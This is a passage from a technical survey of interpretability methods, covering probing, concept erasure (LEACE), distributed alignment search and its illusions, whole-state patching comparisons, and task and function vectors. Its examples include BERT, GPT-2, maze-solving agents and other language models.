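Researchers can test whether a network uses the information that a probe reads by removing that information and checking how the network's output changes. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then computed its output from the altered activations. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

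A linear probe identified parts of speech from BERT's representations with 92% accuracy. Deleting this information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, whereas random deletion cut it only to 90%. The probe also identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much deletion reduced BERT's accuracy. The researchers suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a negative result applies only to the layer tested.

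Deleting dimensions can reduce accuracy regardless of what information they hold. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, which reduced accuracy to 7%. Deleting 738 random dimensions reduced it to 12%, so the drop is only weak evidence about whether the network uses grammatical relations.

*LEACE* (2023) offers a gentler method, based on a proof that linear probes fail completely if and only if every label has the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The smallest edit that does so is

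*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

where μ is the overall average. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360 and still left some information behind. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the apparent place where BERT uses parts of speech depended on how the researchers removed them.

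Several recent results show how easily a removal can be incomplete:

- *The old probe fails but a new one succeeds.* *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed a subspace for the language of a text from several models. In three of them, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, but a retrained probe stayed above 99.7%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends retraining the probe after every removal. When it erased a whole subspace instead of a single direction, no linear probe could recover the information, and the models turned out to depend on it.
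- *The next layer restores the information.* In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE made an object's spatial extent unreadable from the average over all tokens. After the next attention step it was almost as readable as before, because the erasure had not constrained the individual tokens.
- *The property is tied to the output.* He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that if a property correlates with the task, linear erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the property readable among cases with the same answer. An agent's target and its next step are correlated in this way if keys are usually on the left, so the mazes have to be balanced.

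LEACE also does not remove non-linear information. In the example with *c* and *y*, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a non-linear probe would still read the target. But methods for removing non-linear information are improving. After the erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three other kinds of probe could guess the gender of a biography's subject at most 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common answer, while the person's profession was still readable.

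Replacing information may be more reliable than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then checked the edits with separately trained probes. Two removal methods scored about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how completely the edit worked in the final layer. A method that used the same kind of classifiers as one of them, but pushed the activation to the opposite value, scored 1.0. Canby and colleagues suspect that removal is the wrong approach, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Similarly, the key-or-gem agent has often had to seek the gem but has never had to act without a target.

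### Probing networks that solve mazes

The alignment researchers who withdrew their claim about mutual information had compared three networks of the same design. Each network receives a picture of a maze and steers a mouse through it. One goes to the cheese, one goes to the top-right corner, and one is untrained. The researchers trained probes to locate the cheese from the activations of different layers. They predicted that the cheese-seeking network would best preserve the cheese's location, because the other two don't need it.

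In the middle and late layers, the probes located the cheese better in the cheese-seeker. They also beat chance in the untrained network, because its connections carry parts of the picture forward whatever the weights are. As in the comparisons with randomised copies of language models, the trained network's score alone would have overstated the effect of training.

The researchers then added a red gem to the mazes. In the cheese-seeker's later layers, the cheese and the mouse remained easy to locate, while the gem was about as hard to locate as in the untrained network. The gem was also harder than the cheese to locate in the picture itself, which could explain some of the difference. But the mouse was even harder to locate in the picture than the gem, and it was still easy to locate in the later layers. This supports the idea that the network retains the information it needs.

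They proposed a simple detector on this basis, which picks whichever object the probes locate better in the later layers as the probable target. It needs a list of possible targets, and it can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need the cheese's location. It also fails for the corner-seeker, because the top-right corner was readable in all three networks. The experiments included no interventions, so they show which information remains in the later layers but not what the network does with it.

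### Probing a language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues compared what they could decode from GPT-OSS-20B with how it behaved. They took activations from just before and just after the model reasoned about its move, added the coordinates of one cell, and trained linear and MLP probes to predict what that cell contained. The MLP probe was right about 70% of the time overall, and on 11×11 grids it was nearly twice as accurate as the linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, often spreading the goal over several neighbouring cells, but the cell decoded as most likely to hold the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

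They attribute this gap to a non-linear encoding, but the evidence for one is weaker than the gap suggests, because the linear probe can only add a contribution from the coordinates to a contribution from the activation. Going from column 2 to column 6 therefore changes the odds of "goal" against "open" by the same factor in every grid, wherever the goal is. Such a probe couldn't produce a correct map even if the activation listed the goal's row and column as two plain numbers. When the researchers probed for the distance to the goal, which requires no coordinates, the linear probe did about as well as the MLP, explaining 42% of the variation before reasoning compared with the MLP's 40%.

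After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. The accuracy of a separate probe for the model's plan rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move, but fell for sequences of five or more moves. The model may have used the map to choose a move and then stopped maintaining it, much as the starting month stopped mattering once Llama had computed the answer.

The comparison with behaviour is less decisive than it looks. The real grid explained the model's moves better than the decoded map did: on average, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Moves that were wrong on the real grid were often right on the decoded map, but the reverse was at least as common. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Many of the errors in the decoded maps presumably came from the probe rather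 than the model.

The maps also leave out keys, which affected the model's choices even though they were useless. When two paths were equally short, the model took the one with a key 67% of the time. The probes had labels for the agent, the goal, walls and open cells, but not for keys, so they couldn't have revealed a competing target. They also couldn't have read the objective itself, because the instruction to reach the goal square was the same in every run.

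Arghal and colleagues patched whole activations, not just the map they had decoded. Patching a single layer failed in all 456 runs, even at the grid's tokens. Patching every layer worked both at the grid's tokens and at the token just before the action. But patching the grid's tokens in every layer is much like giving the model a different grid, and patching the last token in every layer includes the layer that produces the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

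They infer that the information is distributed across layers. An edit to one layer leaves the original grid available in the others, so the result is equally consistent with several copies of the same map and with many separate mechanisms. Editing only the decoded position of the goal, in all layers, would test more directly whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

### Absence and candidates

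A failed probe can be evidence that information is absent, but only for a specified kind of probe, layer and token position. If, given enough data, no linear probe can predict the objective better than always guessing the most common label, then the objective isn't linearly readable at that layer and position. Later layers may still be able to use it because they are nonlinear. A network could in principle even encrypt a property (*LEACE*), so no practical set of probes can rule out every encoding.

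A linear probe's failure to read an objective matters most to the first view. If an objective that varies between runs lies in a linear subspace and can be swapped there, its values should have different average activations, which a linear probe should be able to tell apart. If linear probes failed at every layer and position, that would be strong evidence against the first view. A successful probe would hardly favour it over the others.

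Researchers can use a successful probe to choose where to intervene, but not to predict the result. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into many features and examined a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The features that mattered to the probe and those that mattered to the model overlapped by only about 12%, and the probe's weights alone weren't enough to identify which ones the model used. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a concept's broader category was often readable in Qwen3 14B along directions that had only a weak effect on the model's words.

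## Does a successful intervention show what the network itself does?

Suppose a researcher finds a direction with DAS, swaps its value, and watches an agent that was heading for the key turn toward the gem. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the direction affects what the agent does. But the agent is running on an activation that the researcher constructed. The swap may have changed a variable that the agent normally uses, or it may have activated a pathway in the network that turns the agent toward the gem but is never used without intervention. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how to distinguish these cases and whether the difference matters.

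### A route that is normally closed

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can open such a route. Their example is a network that copies a number *x* from its input to its output. Its three hidden neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The neuron *h*₃ carries *x* to the output. The neuron *h*₁ also holds *x*, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The neuron *h*₂ is *dormant*, meaning that its value is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output.

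With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping only *h*₁ or only *h*₂ leaves the output at 1. But swapping along the direction halfway between those two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also produces 5. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the halfway direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that component to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

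The swap appears to succeed, but *h*₃ still holds the old number. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected neuron and passed half of it to the dormant neuron, giving that neuron a value it never has when the network runs normally. DAS could return either direction, since both produce the right output every time.

Makelov and colleagues then found something similar in GPT-2. They used the same kind of sentence that researchers had used to find its backup heads, in which Mary and John go to a store and the model has to name the person John gives something to. Earlier research had traced how the model arrives at "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to pick the other name. An MLP block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, between these two groups of heads, seemed to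 contribute almost nothing. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected, because the residual stream it writes to has only 768 dimensions.

DAS nevertheless found a direction in this block that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Swapping the whole block increased the preference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and swapping the disconnected part alone had no effect. They had tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, so its effect wasn't limited to the training sentences. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

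In the residual stream after layer 8, DAS found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so that on average the model preferred the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation. It is close to the direction the name-picking heads are most sensitive to, and removing the part those heads can't read still leaves a 127.5% reduction. They expect misleading directions to be common in MLP blocks between two communicating parts of a model. If so, a researcher who searches every block for an objective will probably find a misleading direction in at least one of them.

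### Can a good explanation fail the same test?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the removal test to *h*₃, the neuron that everyone agrees carries the number. The output depends on the hidden neurons only along the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected. Swapping with only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the original effect, so the test would also classify *h*₃ as an illusion.

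The 20% figure comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Its length is only 0.45, and a swap with such a short vector transfers only part of the difference. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it look even worse. The misleading direction also passes, because its connected part lies along (0, 2, 1) too. The removal test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion by a different calculation.

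Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, where rotating the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of *h*₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix two different components of the model, the MLP's neurons and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues instead treat the ambiguity as real. If one describes the small network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, with one copy of the input cancelling another, more than one direction carries a real copy. The third view predicts this kind of ambiguity.

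Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the model's preference for it without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

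In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues made the larger model GPT2-XL give the wrong city for a landmark. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer. Maze experiments have the same weakness if they use only pairs in which copying the next step gives the predicted move.

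Wu and colleagues would regard normally inactive pathways as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" if there were better evidence for them. Such structure may be enough for a researcher who wants to redirect an agent, but a researcher who wants to learn what the agent is pursuing now has to find structure that it uses without intervention.

### Activations outside the natural range

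A dormant neuron with a value of 2 is one case of a general problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swaps almost inevitably produce activations that no input would. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the rightmost point and the vertical coordinate from the topmost point gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

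The paper also measured the activations produced by three common methods, including Boundless DAS in the setting of the Alpaca experiments. Each method's activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other. This difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, so it doesn't invalidate the methods. For example, if an agent goes right whenever some number is positive, raising that number from 1 to 1.3 doesn't change where it goes.

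The difference is harmful if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In the paper's example, three units can each signal that an input belongs to class A, but one of them is inactive on every natural input. The experimenter adds the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B. The network now answers "A", as predicted, which appears to confirm the hypothesis about how it recognises A. But the only active unit is the one that natural inputs never activate, so it plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

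An edit can also have effects that don't appear until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network's answer depends on a number in the context. The edited network answers "A" when this number is 0.5, but at 0.9 it answers "C", which it would not have done without the edit. Similarly, an agent with an edited goal might behave well in every test maze but unexpectedly in another.

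To keep edits closer to the natural range, the paper adds a second term to the DAS loss that penalises the edited activation's distance from an average of natural activations. For a swap that should produce "seeking the gem, with the key on the left", this average comes from natural runs that fit that description. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

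In a small artificial task, training on the distance alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also transferred better to input classes the search had not used. Across 30 searches, the divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. These results support using the penalty, but a small divergence can still activate a silent unit, and the paper offers no general method for recognising the harmful cases.

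### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping only the learned direction reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, but swapping the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. This is odd, because the entire stream includes that direction. The same thing happens on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a swap of the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate whether the network or the search method causes the excess.

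They use whole-state patching as their reference. It replaces the entire activation at the same site with one that the network itself computed there. Because this involves no learning, they treat its effect as the one the network itself produces.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *w* contain the rate at which the output score rises with each neuron's value. If the score responds in proportion to the change, which is what "to first order" means, then whole-state patching raises the score by *w* · Δ. Swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 moves the activation by (*d* · Δ)*d*, and raises the score by

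(*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ).

The moves along a complete set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to *w* · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

In the simplest example, Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Only the first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, but the output depends on both neurons.

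| What is swapped | Movement of the activation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of the variable, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and *w*, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to the halfway one, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Intervening along the halfway direction has a larger effect because it moves the second neuron, which the change of input does not affect. Intervening along the perpendicular direction moves the second neuron back by the same amount. The negative effect therefore comes from how the experimenter divided up the activation, and the network has no separate mechanism that opposes the variable.

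In general, the average effect of swapping along *d* is *d*ᵀ*Md*, where *M* is the matrix ½(*w*Δᵀ + Δ*w*ᵀ) averaged over all pairs of inputs. This effect always lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of *M*, and the eigenvalues sum to the effect of whole-state patching. In the example, *M* has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The effect of the halfway direction equals the larger eigenvalue, so no other direction has a larger effect.

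If *w* is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on anything that the inputs change. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this case, in which the direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one.

When the output depends on the activation along the same direction for every pair, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of whole-state patching, where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. This factor is 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output in tasks with two possible answers.

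DAS tends to find these exaggerated directions because its usual loss, −log *p*, keeps falling as the probability *p* of the predicted answer approaches 1. Gradient descent therefore keeps favouring directions with larger effects, even after the swap's effect matches that of whole-state patching. An alternative is to minimise the squared difference between the swap's effect and a target, which also penalises effects that are too large.

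### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, the sentiment of film reviews, facts about cities and the sentences about Mary and John. This gave them 1,168 usable task-model combinations. They began with the output of the last layer at the last token. Everything that affects the answer passes through this point, so whole-state patching there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input.

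They trained single directions from the same random starting points with different losses. With the usual loss, the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any direction clearly could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With the squared loss, its effect differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%. The networks and inputs were the same, so the difference must come from the loss.

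In tasks with two possible answers, the angle θ also predicted the largest achievable effect before any training. The median error was between 2.1% and 5.6% for each model whose final scores have no built-in cap. This is good evidence that the geometry explains the excess.

Testing on new examples doesn't remove the problem. The excess persisted in all 13 cases in which Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the two-name task on new sentence templates. Such tests reveal when a direction is fitted to particular training sentences, but they don't detect an exaggeration that works equally well for every sentence. Larger changes, such as a different grammatical construction, often did remove the excess, mostly because no direction could exceed whole-state patching there any more.

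In earlier layers, the effect of whole-state patching depends on the site, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it separately at 18,221 sites in six of the smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. The median of these DAS effects was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, but one in ten was above 43%.

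A film review shows how a learned direction can have such an effect. The review reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source replaces the positive words with negative ones. At "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, whole-state patching had about 10% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while the learned direction had 86%. Holding all later attention patterns at their original values reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%, so the direction had mainly increased later layers' attention to "cherished". Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

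When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the target of the squared loss to the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned directions still had a larger effect than whole-state patching. When they set it to the whole-state effect at the same site, the directions had close to that effect. The average difference between the activations of two classes, which requires no training, produced 88% of the summed whole-state effect. The direction halfway between this difference and the average gradient produced 211%. Whether the effect is exaggerated therefore depends on which direction the experimenter swaps, and training is just an efficient way to find a direction that exaggerates it.

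IIA measures only how often the answer changes, so it can miss the excess effect. If a learned direction and whole-state patching both reach 100%, one may still have a much larger effect on the output. Where whole-state patching gets some answers wrong, the excess can also raise IIA. At 8,800 of the sites where DAS had the larger effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy, with a median of 33% compared with 16% for whole-state patching. A high IIA at a single site is therefore weaker evidence of what the network itself does than it seemed.

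### Whole-state patching as a reference for objectives

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and reporting the learned effect as a multiple of the larger of the two. If the multiple is above one, researchers should attribute the excess to the training objective. If the learned direction has a clear effect but whole-state patching doesn't, they shouldn't conclude that the network uses the site. They should always repeat the learned swap with attention held fixed.

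The comparison concerns only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass without being the right one. In the three-neuron network, the misleading swap passes because it raises the output by 4, exactly as much as whole-state patching does. A larger effect than whole-state patching doesn't show that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in several ways produces one.

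The check needs a further precaution when the variable is an objective. In the pair of runs where the objects change places, the agent goes left for the key in one run and left for the gem in the other. Patching the whole activation copies the source's map along with its goal, so the agent still goes left, while patching only the goal direction sends it right. The goal direction therefore has a much larger effect than the whole activation, and anyone who applied the check mechanically would dismiss the variable they were looking for.

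Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that whole-state patching is expected to fail on a benchmark that requires other attributes to stay unchanged. For an agent, whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when both runs use the same maze but have different goals. Under those conditions, swapping the target direction in the invented agent from earlier sections has the same effect as swapping the whole activation. Researchers still need the rearranged mazes to distinguish the goal from the next step, but they can't use whole-state patching as the reference for those mazes.

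A weak whole-state effect is also ambiguous if the network has several copies of its goal. Replacing one copy entirely may have little effect while the others still encode the old goal, but a learned direction might outweigh them by exaggerating the new one. Tanyel and Ayvaz combine at most two parts of the sentence, so they would miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more. Inside the network, they also tested only single directions, and their first-order theory is less accurate there. The theory only roughly predicts how sites rank by excess, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 of them.

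### A case where only a learned subspace worked

Language models can keep track of several versions of the same fact, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the part of the activation that determines which version the model uses, which they call a router. It resembles a goal variable, which determines whether an agent uses the location of the key or the gem.

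They copied part of an activation from one context into another and measured how often the model switched to the painting's colour. For Qwen2.5-3B, these were the results at layer 34 of 36:

| Part copied | Switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Average difference between the contexts | 58.3% |
| One direction learned with DAS | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
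| Four learned directions | 100% |

Without the random direction for comparison, the average difference's 58.3% might have looked like a partial success. Adding the average difference as a steering vector did no better. It switched the colour 48% of the time, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for 20 random directions of the same strength. Steele and colleagues conclude that only a learned subspace controls the choice.

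The random directions show that the learned subspace contains something special, but DAS tends to find exaggerated effects, and this could be one of them. Whole-state patching would help to decide, but the comparison doesn't include it. In the experiments of Tanyel and Ayvaz, the average difference usually came close to the whole-state effect. If that is also true here, the gap between 58.3% and 100% may be mostly exaggeration. Alternatively, the average difference may be a poor estimate of the router, in which case whole-state patching should work about as well as the learned subspace.

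The subspace might contain a colour instead of a choice between contexts, because the attention heads that write the colour to the output in this model are in layers 31 to 33, just before the swap. Steele and colleagues address this by using sources that have a different colour from the base. The model usually switched to the colour of the painting in its own text, and the source's colour appeared at most 13% of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, for the same reason that the rearranged mazes are good evidence against copying a step.

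Their strongest evidence is that the subspace transfers. They trained eight directions on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and used them on others, such as beliefs and past events. Depending on the model, the answer switched in 79% to 92% of cases on average, compared with 28% to 38% for eight random directions. A subspace that captured only the wording of its training sentences wouldn't transfer this well. But one whose effect was exaggerated in every context might, so transfer can't replace the comparison with whole-state patching.

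They also tested for side effects by giving the models a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. In Qwen, a subspace that changed the reported colour every time never changed the person to whom the model assigned the object. In another model, Falcon3-3B, a similar subspace changed the person 49% of the time. An experimenter who asked Qwen only for the colour could wrongly believe that they had changed what the model took the colour to be, rather than only its report. A subspace that changes an agent's stated goal might likewise leave its choices unchanged.

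### Checks for a claimed objective subspace

These disputes suggest five checks for any claim to have found an objective in a subspace. Even if a subspace passes all five, others may pass too, so searching for alternative accounts is a separate task.

- *Whole-state reference.* Use pairs of runs that differ only in the goal, and compare the subspace with the whole activation at the same site. Report the size of the effect as well as IIA. If the subspace does more, train it again with a loss aimed at the whole-state effect, and see whether it still redirects the agent in rearranged mazes.
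- *Random subspaces.* Compare the result with many random subspaces of the same size. A single one isn't enough: in the experiments with the painting, three random directions at the same layer switched the colour between 2% and 57% of the time. Running the whole search again on a network with random weights shows how much the search can achieve without anything that the network learned.
- *Held-out goals.* New mazes test whether the subspace works in other surroundings, but the agent may also be able to fetch a coin. Learn the subspace from swaps between several other goals, then copy its contents from a run in which the agent seeks the coin. If the agent goes to the coin, the subspace probably represents goals in general. A failure is less informative, because the coin may need a direction that the other goals don't use.
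- *Side effects.* After the swap, the agent should still know where the key is, avoid walls and reach its new target as efficiently as an agent that had this goal from the start. If it can describe its goal, its description and its choices should change together.
- *Natural range.* Compare the edited activations with natural ones from runs with the same goal and maze, using the usual variation between such runs as the yardstick. Look for units that are active only after the edit, and repeat the swap in many different contexts, since a silent pathway may affect behaviour in only a few of them.

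## Do language models hold the task in hand in one subspace?

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model is likely to answer "Yellow". The prompt contains no instruction to name a colour, so the model has to infer the task from the two examples, and its activations must represent that task somewhere. Since 2023, researchers have been copying such activations from one prompt into another. Most of the tasks they have tried have one-word answers, so what happens in tasks with many steps is less clear.

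### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced "Corn" in the prompt above with an unrelated word such as "Plum", because the activation at the final arrow might otherwise already contain "yellow". They saved the entire activation at that arrow after some layer *L* and inserted it at the same point in a run on "Corn →" alone. The second prompt has no examples, so the model could get the task only from the inserted activation, which they called a task vector. As with the rearranged mazes, a copied answer would now be wrong, because it would be the answer for the unrelated word.

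The experiment covered 18 tasks, such as translating a French word or naming a country's capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector inserted in place of the examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither, they were right only 10–20% of the time. The best layer for inserting the vector was usually around the middle of the model.

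A transformer can normally attend to the examples in any layer, so a task vector might have little effect when examples are available. To check, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that put them into the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

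This is whole-state patching, so it locates the task at a token and a layer but not in a subspace. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to a few attention heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which make the task hard to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The heads that mattered most were those whose replacement did most to raise the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the top ten and added up their average outputs:

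*v*_task = sum of the ten heads' average outputs on that task.

They called this sum a function vector and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On prompts with no examples, the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. They tested only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of its existing ability the vector restored. Adding the average of the whole activation to GPT-J raised accuracy only to 9.5%, so the sum of the ten heads' outputs was much more effective at getting the model to do the task.

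The same heads served many different tasks, as one would expect if the model stored the current task in a shared place. Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised the share of completions containing the right opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. The effect disappeared when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, so they infer that it triggers a procedure in later layers rather than supplying the answer itself.

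*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it works nearly as well as the examples do and better than a prompt without them. This tests whether the vector is sufficient, so a vector can pass even if the model has other ways to represent the task when the examples are present.

### Readable throughout the prompt, usable at one token

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined when a usable task vector appears as a model reads its prompt. They gave three Gemma 3 models prompts of questions and answers, each preceded by "Q:" or "A:". After one complete example, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have helped the probe, but its accuracy remained high on nine tasks that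 shared a vocabulary.

Copying those activations into a prompt without examples usually had almost no effect. It worked reliably only at the colon just before the answer. The model therefore seems to build a usable representation of the task each time it is about to answer, instead of keeping one throughout the prompt. A researcher who tried swaps only at other tokens would wrongly conclude that the task couldn't be swapped.

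The readable and usable versions are related but not identical. Probes trained on the other tokens could identify the task at the final colon, perfectly for most tasks and 75–81% of the time for tasks that select or rearrange items in a list. For most tasks, 40–60% of what the probes relied on lay within the 20 main directions in which the usable vectors varied, but for the list tasks only 10–25% did. Swapping the contents of the probe's subspace would therefore miss much of what makes the usable vectors differ.

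In 12 of 14 simple tasks, the task vectors improved along with the model's accuracy as the model saw more examples. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The model got better at both with more examples, but even with 32, the vector restored less than half of the model's accuracy. Counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at a single token doesn't reproduce.

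The results also depend on the method. In Qwen3 models, transfer failed for four tasks, including English-to-French translation, which worked in Gemma. Function vectors failed altogether in Gemma, possibly because they were too weak compared with its activations. Li and colleagues note that replacing an activation in the middle of the model may erase information that earlier layers had computed. A failed transfer is therefore only weak evidence that the task is spread over many mechanisms.

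*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) reports another difficult case. Given the sentence "I do not call customer service often", a model can be asked to find the negation word, "not", or the words that it negates. Vectors for the first task restored 80–90% of correct answers, but those for the second restored between 0% and 50%. The second task's longer answers can't fully explain this gap, because the task remained difficult when the model had to give only the last negated word.

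Longer tasks gave more varied results. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model must translate the first word into French and give the opposite of the second, so "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop". The vector from the colon restored the translation but not the opposite. Inserting the same vector again at the comma produced the next answer less than 1% of the time. An activation from the matching comma in a prompt with examples did so 20–46% of the time, depending on the model, but had almost no effect on later answers.

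The model seems to prepare each part of the task shortly before performing it. The results were still worse than for single tasks, and the researchers suggest that the second part is spread over the colon and the comma. However, one vector was enough for some longer answers, particularly when the task repeated one operation or treated the list as a whole.

### Tasks as weighted mixtures

These experiments treat a task as present or absent, but a few examples often leave it unclear which task they illustrate. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to study this uncertainty. Because they had generated the training data, they could calculate exactly how probable each task was at every point in a sequence.

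In one experiment, a task is a table that gives the probability of each of six symbols following each other symbol, known as a Markov chain. The model sees a sequence and has to work out which table produced it. The researchers define the vector for task *k* as

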